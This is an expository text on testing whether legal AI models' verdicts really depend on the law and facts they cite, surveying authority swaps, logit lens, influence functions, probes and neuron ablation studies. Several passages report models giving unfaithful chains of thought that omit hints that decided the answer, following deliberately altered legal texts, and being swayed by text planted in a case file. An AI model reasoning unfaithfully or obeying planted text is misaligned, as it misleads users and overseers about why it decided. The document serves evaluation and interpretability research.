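In one of the paper's cases, Andy chased Charlie with an axe, bit him and injured him slightly, and Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a language model for law, correctly gave "assault" as the judgment on Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for that judgment by 0.47 and 0.33. But "with a shovel", which describes what Bob did, raised it by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04. By the paper's measure, only 41.5% of the total effect was reliable. BAI-Law-13B,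 trained on Chinese law, reached 44.5%.

They repeated the measurement with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 cases from each of five datasets, and reported that over half of the effects were unreliable. The models could still answer correctly because effects in opposite directions often cancelled out.

The definition of "reliable" probably makes the models look worse than they are. To judge Andy correctly, a reader has to use the phrases about Bob, because they show that Bob caused the death. Yet any AND effect that includes such a phrase counts as unreliable, even if it helps the model tell the two men apart. The word "inference" also overstates what the mathematics guarantees. With enough terms, an AND-OR formula can reproduce the output of any function on 1,024 masked texts. Only a few terms account for most of the effect, which is informative about the model's behaviour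 but doesn't show that the model computes those terms internally.

Another of their cases gives more direct evidence because the researchers changed only the victim's occupation. Two men robbed a victim at knifepoint, and SaulLM answered "robbery" when the text described the victim as a judge. When the researchers changed "a judge" to "a volunteer", the answer became "not mentioned". SaulLM still answered "robbery" when the victim was a lawyer or a policeman, but not when the victim was a programmer. More than 80% of the effects counted as reliable in both the judge and the volunteer versions. A prediction can therefore have a high ratio of reliable effects even when a single irrelevant phrase decides the outcome, and finding that phrase requires editing it.

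### Whether explanations should agree with experts

Several of these studies measure success by agreement with lawyers. Agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it is the wrong test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If a model predicts from paragraph numbers, a faithful explanation highlights those numbers, and lawyers will reject it.

Low agreement has at least two possible causes, a bad explanation or a bad model, and the agreement score can't distinguish them. Deletion and substitution tests can help because they don't depend on what a lawyer would like to see.

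| | Lawyer accepts the passages | Lawyer rejects the passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changes when someone edits them** | The model seems to use legally relevant facts | The model seems to use the wrong facts and needs correcting |
| **Prediction doesn't change** | The explanation is persuasive but may be false | The explanation is of no use |

Agreement measures the model's legal quality only once the edits have confirmed that the passages matter to the model. Santosh and colleagues use it this way to check whether removing shortcuts shifted the model towards better evidence, although their conclusion depends on integrated gradients having identified the right paragraphs.

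Even then, full agreement would be an unreasonable goal, because lawyers disagree with one another, as the judges in *Szuluk* did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xu and others that found low agreement among experts about which passages explain an outcome. Evaluators should compare a model's selection with the range of selections made by several competent lawyers, rather than with one expert's.

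For the prison case, the builder can now replace "unknown" next to F4 with a test result, such as "removing both copies of the rule lowers the probability of a violation from 0.90 to 0.58; removing an unrelated passage of the same length lowers it to 0.89". This result is evidence that the prediction depends on the prison rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule matters for legal basis, necessity or both.

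## Testing whether a conclusion depends on the law it cites

Deleting F4, the prison rule, can show that a system's prediction depends on that fact, but not that the system applied Article 8 to it. The system might have learned only that states tend to lose cases about routine letter-opening, and added the citation because legal answers usually contain one. To test whether the prediction depends on Article 8, the tester has to change the law and keep the facts the same.

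### The authority swap

In an *authority swap*, the tester asks the system to apply two different authorities to the same facts. In the prison case, she asks whether F1 to F4 violate Article 8, then whether they violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Reading a man's letters to his doctor invades his privacy, but nothing in the file suggests that staff mistreated him in a way Article 3 forbids. The verdict should therefore change from "violation" to "no violation". If the system answers "violation" both times, at least one answer is wrong, even if each cites its article well.

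An unchanged verdict is informative only if the correct answers under the two articles differ. Suppose staff had opened a single letter because they reasonably suspected smuggling. The state might well win under Article 8 and would also win under Article 3. A system that answers "no violation" both times could have considered both articles carefully or ignored them both.

A changed verdict is also weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the article changes the legal question as well as the authority. A system could pass by matching topics, such as letters with privacy and beatings with torture. Passing therefore shows that the verdict depends on which article the question names, but not that the system worked through interference, legal basis, aim and necessity.

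### What happened when researchers swapped the authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran this test on seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict. They used four datasets, with about thirty cases per condition.

| Dataset | What the model decides | What changes | Verdicts that changed, by model |
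|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Whether the state violated an article | Article 8 becomes Article 3, or Article 6 becomes Article 14 | 31.0–65.5% |
| US Supreme Court | Whether an opinion belongs to a given area of law | For example, criminal procedure becomes economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | Whether the contract contains a stated obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
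| CaseHOLD (US judgments) | Which of five holdings fits a gap in the text | The cited precedent's name becomes "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The correct authority appeared in 66.7% to 100% of the models' outputs, which is unsurprising because the prompt required them to name one. Their verdicts followed the authority much less reliably. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

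The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts *should* have changed. In CaseHOLD, none should have, because the correct holding is the same whatever name the precedent is given. The surrounding text may contain everything needed to choose the holding, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant. A model that never changes its answer on CaseHOLD could therefore be reasoning well.

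The Strasbourg test used thirty cases, half positive and half negative. If the court had found a violation of Article 8 in fifteen of them and a violation of Article 3 in none, a perfect model would change its verdict in exactly half the cases. The ideal rate could then be 50%, and the observed rates for this swap ranged from 31.0% to 58.6%.

#### The controls

Three further conditions help interpret the Strasbourg result. In the first, the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning, so any change of verdict is noise. In the second, they replaced Article 8 with a placeholder that has no legal standing. In the third, they repeated the swap between the two real articles, using only cases where the correct answers under each article differ. Each figure is the share of verdicts that changed.

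| Model | Question reworded | Placeholder authority | Article 3 replaces Article 8 | The same swap, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Every model changed its verdict more often when the article changed than when only the wording did, so the verdicts depend on the article to some extent. But rewording alone changed roughly one verdict in six, so a tester who runs a single swap could easily mistake sensitivity to wording for dependence on the law.

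The last column is the most informative because a model that always answers correctly would score 100% there. From the mixed sample to these cases, the rate rose for three models and fell for two, although it should have risen sharply for any model that tracks the article. No model changed its verdict in much more than half of these cases, and wherever the verdict stayed the same, at least one of the two answers was wrong. The equivalent rates were 33.3% to 66.7% for the US Supreme Court and 50.0% to 66.7% for contracts, but the contract figures come from only 10 to 12 cases per model.

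Even this column does not separate ignoring the law from misjudging the facts. Suppose a model considers each article separately and is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Its verdict changes when both answers are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would change its verdict 50% of the time. The tester should therefore also count how often *both* answers are correct, which would be 64% for the first model and 25% for the second.

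The placeholder condition is the hardest to interpret. Both Qwen models changed their verdicts more often for an authority with no legal standing than for Article 3, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the prompt being unfamiliar. It is also unclear what a sound model should answer about a provision that doesn't exist. The swap also changes the question, and Sadhu and colleagues treat this problem as unresolved.

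#### How far the results go

With thirty cases per condition, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. Only one of the 30 pairwise comparisons between models in the two main court tests remains significant after correction for multiple testing, so the results don't establish which model follows the law best.

Model size didn't reliably help. Llama-3.3-70B changed 40.0% of its Strasbourg verdicts, within the range of the smaller models, but 76.7% of its US Supreme Court verdicts, the highest figure in the study. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed 33.3% and 70.0% respectively, but these results are approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct the model from published parts. They tested no commercial models, and the findings may not hold for the largest current systems.

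A builder can still use the method, because it doesn't require access to a model's internals. For the prison case, the trace could record the verdicts for the original Article 8 question, a reworded version of it, and Article 3, each over several runs. Text planted in a case file can also sway verdicts, so the tester should first check the file for stray instructions.

### Too much trust in the cited text

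A verdict can also depend too heavily on the cited law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They gave models the two acts, then altered the texts to point towards a wrong answer without stating it. The edits changed an act's effective date, its scope or its rank relative to another act. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading.

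The models tended to follow the altered texts over what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. This is compatible with the authority-swap results, since a model can follow whatever legal text the prompt contains yet respond weakly to the name of an article. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks and most of the models differed.

This suggests two separate tests for a retrieval system. The first checks whether the verdict depends on the text. The tester can openly ask the system to assume that Article 8 lets prisons read every letter, and the verdict on F1 to F4 should then change to "no violation". The second checks whether the system notices a bad source. The tester can insert the same false text without warning, and the system should object to it instead of following it.

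### When the verdict settles

A chain of thought that cites Article 8 before its conclusion may still come from a model that had settled on the conclusion earlier. Sadhu and colleagues looked for the point at which this happens. At the end of each sentence, they took the model's *hidden state*, the vector it has computed at that position, and converted it into probabilities for the next token:

$$P_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_t))$$

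Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden state, LN rescales it, and *W*<sub>*U*</sub> is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. This technique, called the *logit lens*, shows which verdict scores highest partway through the model's reasoning, before the model has written one.

The researchers counted a leaning as confident if the leading verdict scored at least 1.5 times as much as the runner-up. The verdict *settles* at the first sentence from which the confident leaning stays the same. The scores below are invented.

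| Sentence | "Violation" | "No violation" | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Article 8 protects correspondence. | 0.20 | 0.18 | None |
| 2. Prisons may carry out some checks. | 0.25 | 0.40 | No violation |
| 3. Staff read medical letters. | 0.50 | 0.30 | Violation |
| 4. The rule required no suspicion. | 0.60 | 0.20 | Violation |
| 5. Article 8 therefore favours the applicant. | 0.80 | 0.10 | Violation |

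The verdict stops changing at sentence 3, before the text mentions suspicion, the issue that legally decides the case. If this were a real result, a lawyer would have reason to doubt that sentence 4 produced the conclusion.

In the Strasbourg tests, no verdict settled before the model first named the authority. This result means very little, because the models usually repeated the article in their opening sentence and the measurement began only at the end of a sentence, leaving hardly any chance to detect an earlier decision.

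The researchers then checked whether the model named the authority again once the verdict had settled. On the first swap for each dataset, the rate ranged from 20.0% to 70.0% of Strasbourg cases and from 0.0% to 100% of US Supreme Court cases. This rate did not predict how often a model's verdicts changed after a swap. Qwen3-14B named the area of law again in every Supreme Court case, yet its verdicts changed least often. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdicts most often but named the area again in only 10.0% of cases. A model can use an article without repeating its name, so counting repetitions misses some uses.

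The Strasbourg readings are rougher than the others because "VIOLATION" takes several tokens. The researchers had to count related words among the 200 most likely next tokens and correct for words that are common anyway. For Qwen3-8B, turning this correction off moved the settling point in 8 of 30 cases, so a Strasbourg settling point is too rough to support a builder's claim about one particular case.

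### Editing the steps in between

Many legal AI systems fill in a table or checklist before reaching a conclusion. In the prison case, a lawyer might change the entry for necessity from "no" to "yes" and expect the conclusion to change to "no violation".

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether models' answers follow such edits. They used twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and four tasks outside law: grading chemistry answers, checking facts, checking claims against tables and tracing computer code. In each task, a fixed procedure derives the answer from the intermediate steps, so there is one correct answer after every edit.

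The study measured how often a model's answer agreed with its own steps, and then how often it agreed both before and after those steps were edited. In fact-checking, the average was about 0.72 on the first measure and 0.49 on the second. On code, the largest Qwen model scored 0.74 and 0.16, apparently because it could work out the answer from the code and ignore the edited steps. A legal model that can guess the outcome from the facts might likewise ignore edits to a table of elements.

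Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is a drawback for lawyers, whose edits will mostly be corrections.

Stronger instructions to follow the edited steps had inconsistent effects. Training models to prefer answers that followed the edits helped more, raising one model from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading, but it left the same model at about 0.3 on fact-checking. Having the model pass its steps to a program that computed the answer was the most reliable remedy, and it brought the gap between the two measurements below 0.03 for most combinations of model and task.

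For Article 8, a rule program like the one described earlier could compute the conclusion from the table. The model's entry for necessity would still need testing, because the program can't check whether "not necessary" came from weighing the facts.

*JPO* (2026) trains models to predict criminal judgments. To test the link between facts and cited law, its legal collaborators edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases and checked whether the cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law requires. The paper reports that its method made a 7-billion-parameter model substantially more responsive to such facts. In early experiments, the model that wrote the training explanations could see the correct judgment and reasoned backwards from it. A legal model trained on such explanations could learn to do the same.

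### Whether chain of thought explains the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must come from those steps, the text must include everything important that influenced the answer, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field. The last condition goes beyond faithfulness as defined here, because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

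Models often fail the completeness condition. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and other researchers argue that tests of this kind overstate the problem. Still, 3 of 13 recent papers on law and finance that used chain of thought relied on it as an account of how the model reasons, according to a classification by GPT-4o.

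Some results for legal questions are better. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the chains of thought of twelve open models. They counted an output as faithful if the insertion changed the position taken in the later reasoning or the answer, and the text explained any change of position. Across seven tasks, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Multiple-choice legal questions had the highest average faithfulness at 70.2%, compared with 24.2% for writing code.

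Han and colleagues think models score well on law because a legal question can be argued in several defensible ways, so a model can continue from an odd premise without contradicting itself. In mathematics or code, it has to correct the error and often does so without saying so. But a model that follows bad legal reasoning to a wrong answer counts as faithful on this test. The legal scores also ranged from 39.6% to 91.0%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

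*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that reading a model's explanation helps to predict what the model does. About 7% of explanations from frontier models, and 15% of those from two small models, misled every model that was making the predictions. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas and most on predicting diabetes. Deciding necessity under Article 8 is probably closer to a moral dilemma, since it requires weighing one interest against another.

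These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some omit what decided a particular case. Someone monitoring thousands of answers may find chains of thought useful even if a small share are misleading. But an applicant who wants to know why he lost has only one explanation, and he can't tell from its text whether it is misleading.

### Good reasoning is not evidence of dependence

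Lawyers can judge the quality of a written analysis, but that doesn't show whether the analysis produced the conclusion. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent judgments from the European Court of Human Rights on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case and wrote an assessment and a prediction. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's assessments with the court's in 22 of the cases.

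The students found nearly all the steps of the legal test in the assessments. GPT-5.4 scored 3.95 out of 5 for comprehensiveness with no guidance on how to reason, and 4.45 with an expert's description of the steps. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been 77% accurate.

The students considered proportionality the weakest part. In one case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which involved printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that large numbers of printouts could hide messages from outside and that checking them all would overburden the staff, so it found the restriction proportionate. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point and scored 2 out of 5 on proportionality. It also wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful, but didn't conclude that it was.

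Across 60 ratings, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the prediction was correct (*r* = 0.08). Only about five of the 22 cases ended without a violation, so the study was unlikely to detect any but a strong relationship.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the predictions depended on the cited law. Nobody changed the facts or the article to see whether the prediction changed, so GPT-5.4 could have written an excellent assessment but predicted a win because most applicants win. Its citations don't show dependence either, because the prompt listed the judgments the court had cited and asked the model to place them. OpenAI also doesn't release the model's full internal reasoning, which was on average longer than the visible assessment under all three prompts.

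Automated grading wouldn't solve this problem. Three leading language models rated the same assessments and agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33 for comprehensiveness). The models apparently share a standard that differs from the students'.

### The precedents behind a classifier's prediction

An Article 8 classifier receives only the facts, so it has no citation to swap. Any case law it has learned came from its training cases. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) therefore treats the training cases as the classifier's precedents and measures how much each one affects a prediction.

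The direct way to find out whether the classifier relies on *Jankauskas* would be to remove that case from the training data, retrain, and see how the prediction for F1 to F4 changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, this would take more than 8,000 rounds of training. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without any retraining:

$$\iota(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_{z}(\theta^*)$$

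Here *z* is the training case, *z′* is the new case and *θ*\* denotes the trained model's parameters. The loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the model is on a case, and its gradient ∇*ℓ* shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. The matrix *H* describes how the total training loss curves around *θ*\*, and its inverse is used to convert extra weight on *z* into a change in the parameters. The resulting score estimates how the loss on *z′* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training. A negative score means *z* helps the model get *z′* right. The estimate holds for very small changes in weight, so it only approximates the effect of removing a case.

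Valvoda and Cotterell then compared these scores with the precedents that matter to judges. A judge *applies* a precedent by reaching the same result and *distinguishes* it by explaining why the new case should end differently. In the prison case, a judge would apply *Jankauskas* and distinguish a judgment that allowed a prison to open letters because there was evidence of smuggling.

The researchers identified relevant precedents in two ways: a narrow set of cases that the court cited in its judgment, and a broad set of earlier cases in which applicants had alleged violations of the same articles. The table gives the correlations with the broad set for their best-matching model, a version of LEGAL-BERT.

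| | Earlier case: violation | Earlier case: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **New case: violation** | Applied: 0.180 | Distinguished: −0.023 |
| **New case: no violation** | Distinguished: −0.026 | Applied: 0.027 |

The only notable correlation was weak, and it was for earlier violations that support a new one. For the cases the court cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. More accurate models didn't match the judges more closely. The most accurate model had an F1 score of 0.68 and an overall correlation of 0.085, while the model that matched the judges best had an F1 score of 0.67 and an overall correlation of 0.157.

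The near-zero correlations for distinguished cases are the most serious finding for law. In the prison case, the state's lawyer would cite judgments that allowed checks on letters, and the applicant would have to explain why his case is different. These results give no evidence that the models make that comparison.

Some of the mismatch was to be expected, because judges often cite a case for its statement of a legal test, whatever its facts, while these models learn only from facts and outcomes. A judgment's citations also reflect the choices of one panel, which leaves out many cases it could have cited. A low correlation therefore shows that the models use past cases differently from judges, but it doesn't show that each prediction rests on irrelevant cases.

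The method is still useful for a single prediction. A builder can give a lawyer a list of the ten training cases with the most influence on F1 to F4. If they concern prisoners' letters, the prediction at least has a relevant basis. If they are mostly unrelated complaints against the same state, the lawyer has a reason, not apparent from the facts alone, to distrust the prediction. The list shouldn't appear in the trace as cited authority, because the classifier wasn't trained on the court's reasoning in any of those cases.

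## Looking for legal reasoning inside the model

Deleting F4 (the prison rule) or swapping Article 8 for Article 3 can show that a verdict depends on that fact or article, but not how the model used F4. The model may have treated the rule as a legal basis, as a reason why the reading was disproportionate, or as a phrase common in cases that states lose. To tell which, researchers have to look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

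*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions about a model's internals: whether it encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm connects the input to the output. The main methods address different questions, and most overclaiming comes from treating evidence for one as an answer to another.

| Method | What the tester does | What a good result supports |
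|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read a concept from the activations | The information is there |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Splits the activations into many candidate features and looks for one that tracks the concept | The information is there, in a form a person can inspect |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run of the model into another | These activations affect the verdict |
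| Attribution graph | Estimates how features pass influence from the text to the answer | This is a possible route, still to be tested |

### Reading a concept from the activations

To probe for the fact "the rule required no suspicion", a tester collects passages with and without it, runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. She then trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, to tell the two groups apart, leaving the model unchanged. If the classifier works on new passages, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it to reach a verdict.

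*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) is the closest work on legal concepts. It uses a catalogue of 26 factors, in the sense used in argument models, from American trade-secret disputes. One example is "the plaintiff adopted no security measures". Zhang and Ashley ran three small open models on several thousand short stories, written by a language model, that each expressed a factor. They scored probes on the models' layers by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a passage with the factor above one without it (0.5 is guessing). At the best layer, every factor scored at least 0.998 in all three models.

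However, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well, so the probes may have detected typical wording rather than a legal concept. Zhang and Ashley propose a harder test that changes the legal facts but barely changes the wording. For the prison case, a tester could compare "staff may read letters whether or not they suspect smuggling" with "staff may read letters only if they suspect smuggling".

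#### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to point to one neuron for each concept, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps as

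$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

*x* is the activation vector, *f*(*x*) is the list of feature strengths and *x̂* is the reconstruction. *W* and *b* are learned numbers, and *σ* is a function that, for example, turns negative values into 0. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features.

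Zhang and Ashley tested how well such features track the legal factors. At the middle layer they examined, the best single feature had an average AUC of about 0.95 in each model, and five features together reached about 0.99. Five randomly chosen features scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

Some features merged legally distinct facts. In the smallest model, the same feature best indicated both whether a product could be reverse-engineered and whether the defendant had done so. A similar feature in the prison case might respond both to a rule that lets staff read every letter and to staff reading every letter. The permission makes the rule too broad, while the staff's conduct only describes what happened.

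Feature labels also need to be read with care. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lists a feature in the old model GPT-2 small that GPT-3.5 labelled "terms related to legal principles or regulations". The label is a guess at what the feature responds to. Even if the feature is active on the prison file, it may not affect the verdict.

Zhang and Ashley never changed a feature to see whether an output changed, and their models didn't decide any cases. There is very little other research, and no work published by October 2026 appears to have located a rule such as Article 8, or a principle such as proportionality, inside a model and shown that it affects a legal verdict.

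### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation inside a model affects its answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small logic puzzles, which resemble applying a rule to facts. In one prompt, A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A or not B". The model has to work out C, which is true. A second prompt changes B to true, which makes C false. The researchers save an activation from the first run, insert it at the same place in the second, and measure how far the model's answer moves back towards "true".

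When the facts came first, the influential activations were on the facts in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. But the researchers analysed only pairs that a model had answered correctly both times (38.4% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B), so the pattern may not hold when a model makes a mistake.

#### A proposed test for Article 8

Sadhu and colleagues suggest that patching the representation of the authority would be a more direct causal test than their authority swap, but they didn't run that test. The design below is a proposal for the prison case, and its figures are invented.

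1. Write two prompts that differ only in the article number, 8 or 3. Put the question before the facts and ask for YES or NO, because "violation" may take several tokens.
2. Check that the model answers YES for Article 8 and NO for Article 3, and that rewording the question doesn't change this.
3. Run the Article 8 prompt and save the activations on the words of F4.
4. Run the Article 3 prompt, replace its activations on F4 with the saved ones, one layer at a time, and record the probability of YES minus that of NO.

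The order in the first step matters because these models process text from left to right. If the facts came first, the activations on F4 would be identical in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other would change nothing.

Suppose the difference is 0.75 for Article 8 and −0.75 for Article 3, and patching F4 at one layer raises the Article 3 figure to 0.15. The patch has closed 0.90 of the 1.50 gap between the two figures, or 60%. This would mean that the model processed the prison rule differently because the question named Article 8, and that this change in processing affected its answer, which an authority swap alone can't establish.

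Two controls would rule out simpler explanations. The activations on F4 might encode only which article the question named, which is the likelier explanation if patching an unrelated sentence moves the verdict just as far. The activations might also encode a general lean towards YES. To check for this, the tester should include cases where the right answer is NO under Article 8 and YES under Article 3. In those cases, the same kind of patch should push the verdict towards NO.

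Even a clean result would not show that the model weighed the prisoner's interests against the state's. It might also not carry over to a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and most legal tools write out their reasoning. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, disabling three attention heads reduced the accuracy of Gemma-4-26B's direct answers to chance. With the heads still disabled, accuracy returned to 100% when the model used a chain of thought, so it evidently had another way to reach the answer.

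### Mapping a whole route

An attribution graph is meant to show the path from the text to the answer. Its nodes are input words, features and possible outputs, and each arrow has an estimate of how much one node contributed to the next. In the prison case, a graph might lead from "whether or not anyone suspected smuggling" through a feature for indiscriminate measures to "violation". Such a graph would be the closest thing to a trace of the legal argument inside the model.

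The arrows are estimates, though. *Scalable Circuit Learning*, for example, finds statistical links between features with a form of regression that drops most of the weak ones. A graph built on sparse autoencoders also leaves out whatever they fail to reconstruct, and somebody has to name the features. To check the invented graph, the tester would need to suppress the "indiscriminate measures" feature and see whether the verdict changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes probes, attention maps and written rationales as useful clues but not mechanistic explanations by themselves.

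### Switching off the neurons behind legal answers

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did intervene on models that were answering legal questions. They wanted to know whether some neurons matter specifically for law. Each neuron's score is its activation *h* times the gradient of *p*, the probability the model gives to the correct answer:

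$$\text{score} = h \times \frac{\partial p}{\partial h}$$

The score estimates how far the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's activation became 0. For example, with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, the estimated fall is 0.06. The estimate assumes that the probability changes linearly with the activation and treats each neuron separately, so it can be quite inaccurate when thousands of neurons change together.

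They averaged the scores over a set of training questions, selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each task and set them to 0 while the model answered test questions. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to 0. They did this in seven open-weight models on three legal benchmarks: LexEval (Chinese law), CaseHOLD (American judgments) and LEXam (Swiss law exams). Four other benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

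Each legal cell below lists the model's accuracy in percent when intact, with the selected neurons turned off, and with random neurons turned off, in that order. "Shared" neurons are in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks.

| Model | LexEval | CaseHOLD | LEXam | Neurons off | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5 / 0.0 / 59.9 | 67.8 / 0.2 / 65.0 | 14.2 / 1.4 / 43.6 | 5,529 | 316 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.4 / 0.1 / 66.5 | 70.8 / 0.2 / 71.0 | 24.0 / 4.6 / 31.6 | 8,396 | 474 |
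| Gemma-3-12B | 28.5 / 0.4 / 51.6 | 47.3 / 7.2 / 62.6 | 39.8 / 1.2 / 7.4 | 9,338 | 1,310 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.4 / 0.1 / 6.5 | 11.8 / 1.4 / 37.4 | 18.2 / 1.4 / 14.8 | 4,945 | 359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.2 / 0.0 / 18.3 | 20.0 / 15.0 / 46.6 | 20.8 / 0.0 / 13.0 | 1,305 | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 13.4 / 0.5 / 37.4 | 48.8 / 4.2 / 60.8 | 18.2 / 0.0 / 18.2 | 5,488 | 1,078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 / 0.0 / 46.4 | 53.4 / 0.0 / 64.4 | 35.0 / 0.0 / 9.8 | 5,570 | 2,055 |

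Switching off the selected neurons reduced nearly every score to almost zero, including on the other four benchmarks. On mathematics, for example, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80.1 to 0.8, but only to 74.9 when random neurons were switched off.

The researchers then switched off one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS, performance on the other tasks mostly held up. In both Qwen3 models, performance collapsed on nearly all tasks, and Onami and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to claim they had isolated neurons for one domain. When they left the shared neurons switched on, the damage was mostly limited to the chosen task in all seven models.

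They also report that the three legal benchmarks share relatively many selected neurons, and that in three models, switching off one legal task's neurons tended weakly to harm performance on the other two. They suggest that some components may serve legal reasoning across jurisdictions.

#### What the collapse means

The published figures give several reasons to doubt that these are neurons for legal knowledge. Except where noted, these objections are interpretations of the paper's tables, not the paper's own conclusions.

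The suppressed scores on CaseHOLD and PIQA are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. CaseHOLD offers five options, so a model that had forgotten all its law but could still pick one would score about 20%. Six of the seven models scored 7.2% or less. On PIQA, a common-sense benchmark with two options, guessing would score about 50%, but six models scored below 3%. The most likely explanation is that the damaged models usually failed to produce a usable answer. The LEXam scores are harder to judge because *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides versions with between 4 and 32 options, so guessing could score anywhere from 25% to about 3%. Onami and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

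Switching off just a few neurons can break a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while switching off neurons. With two off, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.46. With a third off, the probability fell to 0.000005. This drop doesn't show that those three neurons hold the model's knowledge of geography, and Onami and colleagues switched off more than a thousand at a time.

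The random control is also a problem. Random suppression raised accuracy in 13 of the 21 legal comparisons, ten times by more than ten points, although Onami and colleagues write that it leaves performance almost identical to the baseline. Qwen3-8B went from 14.2% to 43.6% on LEXam. Random suppression shouldn't improve a model's knowledge of Swiss law, so perhaps the intact models often answered in a form the scoring missed, and the suppression happened to change that form. Gemma-4's score of 0.76% on two-option questions before any suppression also suggests a scoring problem. Random suppression could also greatly reduce accuracy, as when it cut Gemma-3 from 39.8% to 7.4% on LEXam.

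The tests across tasks are the best evidence for the researchers' view. A model that fails on CaseHOLD but still answers medical questions hasn't lost the ability to answer in general, but it may have lost the ability to handle one benchmark's format. In LEXam's four-option questions, for instance, every option refers to numbered statements, such as "i and iii" (*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, 2026), whereas CaseHOLD's options are full holdings.

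In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and common sense. Onami and colleagues interpret this as a sign of neurons for general reasoning, but the format of the benchmarks could also explain it. All five benchmarks for law, medicine and common sense are multiple choice, unlike those for mathematics and translation.

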